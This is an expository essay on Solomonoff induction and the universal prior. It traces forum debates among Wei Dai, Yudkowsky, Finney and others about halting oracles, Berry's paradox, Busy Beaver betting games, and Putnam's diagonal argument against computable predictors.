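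A box that is right about every program up to size S therefore contains about as much information as the first S bits of Chaitin's number. Nobody can compress those bits, so the weight the prior gives the box roughly halves each time S goes up by one. A person's probability would level off somewhere above zero as S grew, because they would accept that the aliens might be telling the truth.

Testing doesn't close this gap. Even if the box has been right about every program up to size S, the AI gives it only a 2^(-100) chance of being right about every program up to size S + 100. Goertzel accepted that the two probabilities differ this way, but he blamed the use of program length and still thought someone could formalise induction.

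### Is the box a trick?

Finney sided with the AI. He told Dai that a true halting oracle would have to contain an actual infinity, since people have proved that no finite process can solve the halting problem. Physicists usually treat an infinity in a theory as a sign that the theory is wrong. But Finney admitted that this attitude doesn't come from observation, and that even Newton's theory of gravity would allow a halting oracle if particles were perfect points. He thought we could either keep believing that the box is a trick, because a trick requires only very large numbers, or let the tests change our minds about mathematics. He concluded that if we accept the universal prior, an honest alien with a halting oracle deserves no more thought than a formula that is obviously both true and false.

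Finney's position is consistent, but it means that no test could change his mind. He was less confident a day later, when he wrote in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* that we shouldn't base a theory of all universes on the prior unless we are absolutely certain that halting oracles can't exist. He had also noticed that UDASSA uses an uncomputable formula to determine what people experience. If UDASSA is true, people are already in contact with the kind of infinity he had been calling impossible.

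Finney also asked Dai how the scientists could test the box. If they can check its answers, it might only be very good at problems whose answers are easy to check. A fast method for all such problems would exist if P equals NP, which is still an open question. Dai suggested puzzles built around a hidden solution, such as a map designed to have a known shortest route, but a fast solver would pass that test too. Bruno Marchal, another contributor, thought that success would show only how far ahead of us the aliens were in mathematics. Finney added that a box able to solve every problem we gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

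### Why a stronger machine does not help

The simplest fix would be to give the machine that runs the hypotheses a halting oracle. The prior would then include worlds with boxes like the aliens'. But the proof that no computer can solve the halting problem for all computers also shows that no machine with a halting oracle can decide which machines of its own kind will halt. A second group of aliens could therefore sell a box that the new prior rules out.

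Dai had earlier proposed measuring the length of an object's description in set theory, in which mathematicians can express nearly all of mathematics, instead of the length of a program that computes the object. With an alphabet of n symbols, a description of length l would contribute n^(-l) to the object's weight. A description can define an object without giving a way to compute it, so halting oracles get some weight. But Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own statements. A device that correctly labels every statement of set theory as true or false therefore has no description in set theory.

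| What the prior counts | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Programs for ordinary computers | A halting oracle for ordinary computers |
| Programs for computers with that oracle | A halting oracle for those computers |
| Descriptions in set theory | A device that recognises truth in set theory |

Finney drew the opposite lesson from this and preferred to stay with ordinary computers, because there is no natural place to stop once you allow infinities.

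Dai returned to the truth-telling device in 2012, in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that the device should have zero probability because it can't consistently exist. If it reports every truth about the universe, someone could ask whether it will answer "no" to that very question. Dai answered that his device reports only truths of a formal logic, which is simpler than the universe that contains the device. They then disagreed about which mathematical objects the logic describes, and did not resolve this.

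### An argument against every prior

Dai later found a more general argument using Berry's paradox, which comes from phrases such as "the smallest integer that nobody can define in under twelve words". The phrase seems to define that integer in eleven words. *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) was a reply to Abram Demski, who wanted a universal prior that allowed for uncomputable universes.

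Suppose a prior P gives the number 1 a probability of 1/2, the number 2 a probability of 1/4, and so on. The first number to which P gives less than one in a million is 20. Replacing "one in a million" with 1/3^^^3, in the arrow notation from Pascal's mugging, doesn't lengthen the description, but P gives the number it now describes almost no weight. A prior that favours things with short descriptions should give this number far more. The same happens with any P, because its probabilities can't add up to more than 1 and so must eventually fall below any positive threshold.

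This P is easy to compute, so a program can find the number and the universal prior gives it a reasonable weight. The problem arises when P is the universal prior itself. No program can compute that P, so the number has a short description in words but may have no short program. A reader of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* objected that the words wouldn't count as a description under the prior. Dai asked how we could be so sure that no uncomputable physics would allow a device that finds the number and shows it to us.

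Demski wondered whether the argument works only if description length is all that matters. Dai answered with a version that uses only dominance. In it, a rival prior P′ gives probability 1/3^n to the first object whose probability under P is below 1/3^^^n, and is proportional to P everywhere else. For n = 2, P′ gives the object 1/9 while P gives it less than one in 7.6 trillion, so P′ gives it at least 847 billion times as much. For n = 3, the ratio is far too large to write out. P therefore doesn't dominate P′.

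However, we can describe P′ only in a language rich enough to refer to P. By this argument, no prior dominates every describable prior, but this need not worry anyone who only wants a prior that dominates the computable ones.

### Does the prior need to describe the world?

This was essentially Yudkowsky's defence. He told Dai that Solomonoff's prior doesn't assume that the universe is computable. It only has to do as well as any computable probability distribution over the universe. A physicist who believes in uncomputable physics still reasons with a brain, and if that brain is computable, its forecasts are in the mixture.

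Dominance supports him because it holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. *Solomonoff induction* develops the same idea as an alternative to assuming that nature is computable. It recalls the statistician Schervish's joke that, to his knowledge, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". If our methods are computable anyway, we might settle for a predictor that does well whenever any of them does.

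Yudkowsky's defence also changes what the AI should conclude about the aliens' box. A short program could treat each of the box's answers as a coin toss and predict that nobody will ever see the box proved wrong. If the box says that a program will run forever, this predictor is certain that no one will see that program stop. The universal prior must do almost as well, so after a modest number of tests the AI should expect the box to be right wherever anyone can check. The AI can still give a probability of 2^(-100) to the whole list of longer answers being right, because it can't tell in advance what the right answers are. So it seems the AI should have allowed the sale, even though it would never believe that the box was a true oracle.

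Dai agreed that a computable person couldn't beat the universal prior at prediction, but wondered about someone who added an uncomputable device to their mind. Demski noted that some uncomputable priors dominate the universal prior, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't single it out as the best. Two weeks later Dai tried to show that even a very simple program could beat the universal prior.

### A sequence that defeats every guess

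He imagined a being with a more powerful kind of computer that can calculate the universal predictor's probabilities. In each round, the being picks the bit with the lower predicted probability. Legg used the same method against computable predictors, but here the resulting sequence is uncomputable, because no program can calculate the probabilities that determine it.

The predictor's rival is a program that always guesses 0. With invented probabilities, the first five rounds might look like this:

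| Round | Predictor's probability of 0 | Its guess | Next bit | Rival right? | Predictor's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | no | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0 | 1 | no | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.505 | 0 | 1 | no | 1.01 |

The universal predictor is wrong every time. The rival is right whenever the predictor guesses 1, which must happen infinitely often, because if the predictor kept guessing 0, every bit would be 1 and it would eventually switch to guessing 1. Dai concluded that the rival's lead grows without limit.

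Yudkowsky objected that the game should not be scored by counting wrong guesses. The best proofs about the universal prior concern the log score, on which the predictor does almost as well as anyone could. In the table it has lost about 5.58 bits, while a predictor that gives each bit a probability of one half would have lost 5. If that coin-toss predictor has a 10-bit program, the universal predictor can never fall more than about 10 bits behind it, so its probabilities must approach one half. After a million rounds it will have made a million wrong guesses, but its log loss will be at most about 1,000,010 bits, compared with the coin-toss predictor's 1,000,000.

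Whether this matters depends on what someone does with the probabilities. If an agent must bet a dollar at even odds in each round, and always bets on the bit it considers slightly more likely, it loses a million dollars in a million rounds. If it may decline to bet, and each bet carries a one-cent fee, it bets only when it gives its guess a probability above 0.505. Each such mistake puts it at least 0.0145 bits further behind the coin-toss predictor, so a limit of 10 bits allows fewer than 700 bets. The agent's losses stay small because of the fee, since the limit on the log score alone doesn't prevent the million-dollar loss.

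Dai replied that Hutter had also proved bounds on the number of wrong guesses. Those bounds compare the predictor with one that knows the true source, and they assume that the source is computable. Yudkowsky wasn't impressed by a defeat that required a strictly more intelligent opponent, since such an opponent can make any decision process look foolish. He asked for a more natural case.

### Bets that nobody can price

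Dai's next examples used Busy Beaver numbers. Aaronson (2021), in *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion*, defines BB(n) as the largest number of steps an n-state Turing machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870. *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* explains that establishing this value required a proof that every five-state machine that runs for more steps never halts. BB(n) grows faster than any function a program can compute.

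Suppose you believe that the next symbol will be 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). You can't calculate either number, but you know that BB(101) is larger, so the bet is worth more than a certain payoff of 1. Dai thought this showed that a computable agent doesn't need computable probabilities, only a proof that one choice has a higher expected utility than another. He admitted that the agent would often find no proof either way, and that he had no theory of what it should do then.

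He had used the same numbers in 2008, in the comments under *Complexity and Intelligence*. In that game the input is BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on, which begins 101111110. At each point the players give the probability of ever seeing another 0. During a very long run of ones, the universal predictor has to rule out more and more programs that predicted a 0 by now, while the program that prints ones forever still fits the input. Its probability of another 0 can therefore fall as close to zero as you like. But a mathematician who suspects that these are Busy Beaver numbers keeps expecting another 0.

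Yudkowsky answered that if you keep asking the mathematician for the probability that the next symbol is 0, the replies form a computable predictor that is already in the mixture. If the mathematician is sure that a 0 will come but gives too little probability to every particular place for it, the mathematician's beliefs are inconsistent. He thought it fairer to ask both players separately whether a 0 would ever appear. Dai replied that the mathematician isn't behaving like a Bayesian. When the 0 fails to appear, the mathematician decides that the next Busy Beaver number is larger than expected, rather than losing confidence in the pattern.

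In June 2009 Dai turned this into a betting game with no opponent. The runs of ones now have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. A bet on 1 pays 2^(-100) whatever comes next. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, so it is the better bet only if the probability of a 0 is above 2^(-100).

The doubling matters because neighbouring Busy Beaver numbers may be too easy to work out from each other. Dai's game needs each new number to take more than 100 extra bits. For a version of BB that measures programs in bits, *Evolving busy beavers* (2025) proves that, for almost all n, someone who knows BB(n) can find BB(n + 1) using a number of extra bits that grows no faster than log log n. Even when n is 10^100, log log n is only about 8.

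After the first few runs, a mathematician should always bet on 1. No program can predict where the next 0 will fall, and by the time it arrives, the small payments for betting on 1 will add up to far more than 1. But the universal predictor gives extra weight to any place with a short description. After a run of length B, it assigns a probability above 2^(-100) to the next run ending at 2B, B² or some other simple function of B, so it bets on 0 there and loses the small payment.

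Fewer than 2^100 places have such short descriptions, so these bets cost less than 1 in total during each run. There are infinitely many runs, so Dai argued that the agent falls behind without limit. But the long runs pay so much that the agent loses a shrinking share of its winnings. Dai anticipated this objection and suggested a different uncomputable sequence, in which each number exceeds the last by at most 2^101.

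In this game, a program can bet better than the universal predictor but forecast worse. If it gives 0 a constant probability of 2^(-101), it always bets on 1, as the mathematician does. But over a run of BB(256) ones, its tiny losses in log score add up to an enormous total, and the universal predictor gets a far better score. Yudkowsky had asked for a natural example of good beliefs leading to bad decisions, but he did not answer this one in the thread.

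A week later Dai noticed that Schmidhuber had already designed an agent, the Gödel machine, that changes its strategy when it can prove the change is an improvement. Dai wanted a machine that would also accept changes that were only likely to be improvements. He also noted that Schmidhuber's design requires formal assumptions about the environment, and that nobody knew how to formalise the assumption that the world has a short mathematical description. After that, the thread contained only a link to Demski's thoughts on how uncomputable models might be useful in everyday life.

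### Putnam's diagonal argument

Yudkowsky's defence compares the universal prior with reasoners that a computer can run, but no computer can run the prior itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that this is unavoidable, in an argument against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formal logic for learning from experience. *Solomonoff induction* reduces Putnam's argument to two requirements that no universal predictor can meet together: it must eventually learn every computable pattern, and it must be computable.

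No predictor meets both, because a program can run any computable predictor and defeat it with the trick Legg later used. Unlike the being in Dai's game, this program needs no special powers.

Solomonoff's theory seems at first to offer a compromise. A program can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs and adding up the weights of those whose output begins with x. The estimates never fall, so once one passes 0.5, M(x) must be above 0.5. M itself belongs to the class of all hypotheses that a program can approximate in this way, so it escapes Putnam's argument.

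But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and both estimates keep rising. *Solomonoff induction* proves that no program can approximate the ratio from below. If a program could, you could use it to find a number of ones after which the predictor gives another 1 a probability above one half, write that many ones, and then write a 0. Repeating this would produce a computable sequence on which the predictor is badly wrong at every 0, although it is supposed to learn all such sequences. The estimates of its predictions eventually settle, but they can rise and fall first, and you never know when they have settled.

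Allowing predictors of this weaker kind doesn't help, because Putnam's argument also works against them if the opponent has a halting oracle. The same problem arises at each higher level, much as each new prior in Dai's story fails to allow for the next box.

### What happens to approximations

Anyone using the universal prior must eventually stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and it will fail to predict some computable pattern. *Solomonoff induction* adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the universal prior for some choice of universal machine and limits on computation. Advice to approximate the prior therefore gives a designer very little guidance.

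This also weakens the usual answer to the problem of choosing a machine. Ideal predictors based on different machines are almost certain to agree in the long run if a computable process produces the data, though on some uncomputable sequences they never agree. Approximations of these predictors aren't guaranteed to agree even when the process is computable. As *Solomonoff induction* points out, a defender of the theory therefore can't both use approximations to make it practical and rely on long-run agreement to make the choice of machine unimportant.

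Suppose one approximation has such strict limits that it can include only one hypothesis, a fair coin, while a second can also include a program that prints 010101 and so on forever. If the data follow that pattern, the second soon assigns each next bit a probability near 1, while the first still assigns it one half, however much data arrives. The probability that the pattern will hold for another 100 bits is then 2^(-100) under the first and nearly 1 under the second.
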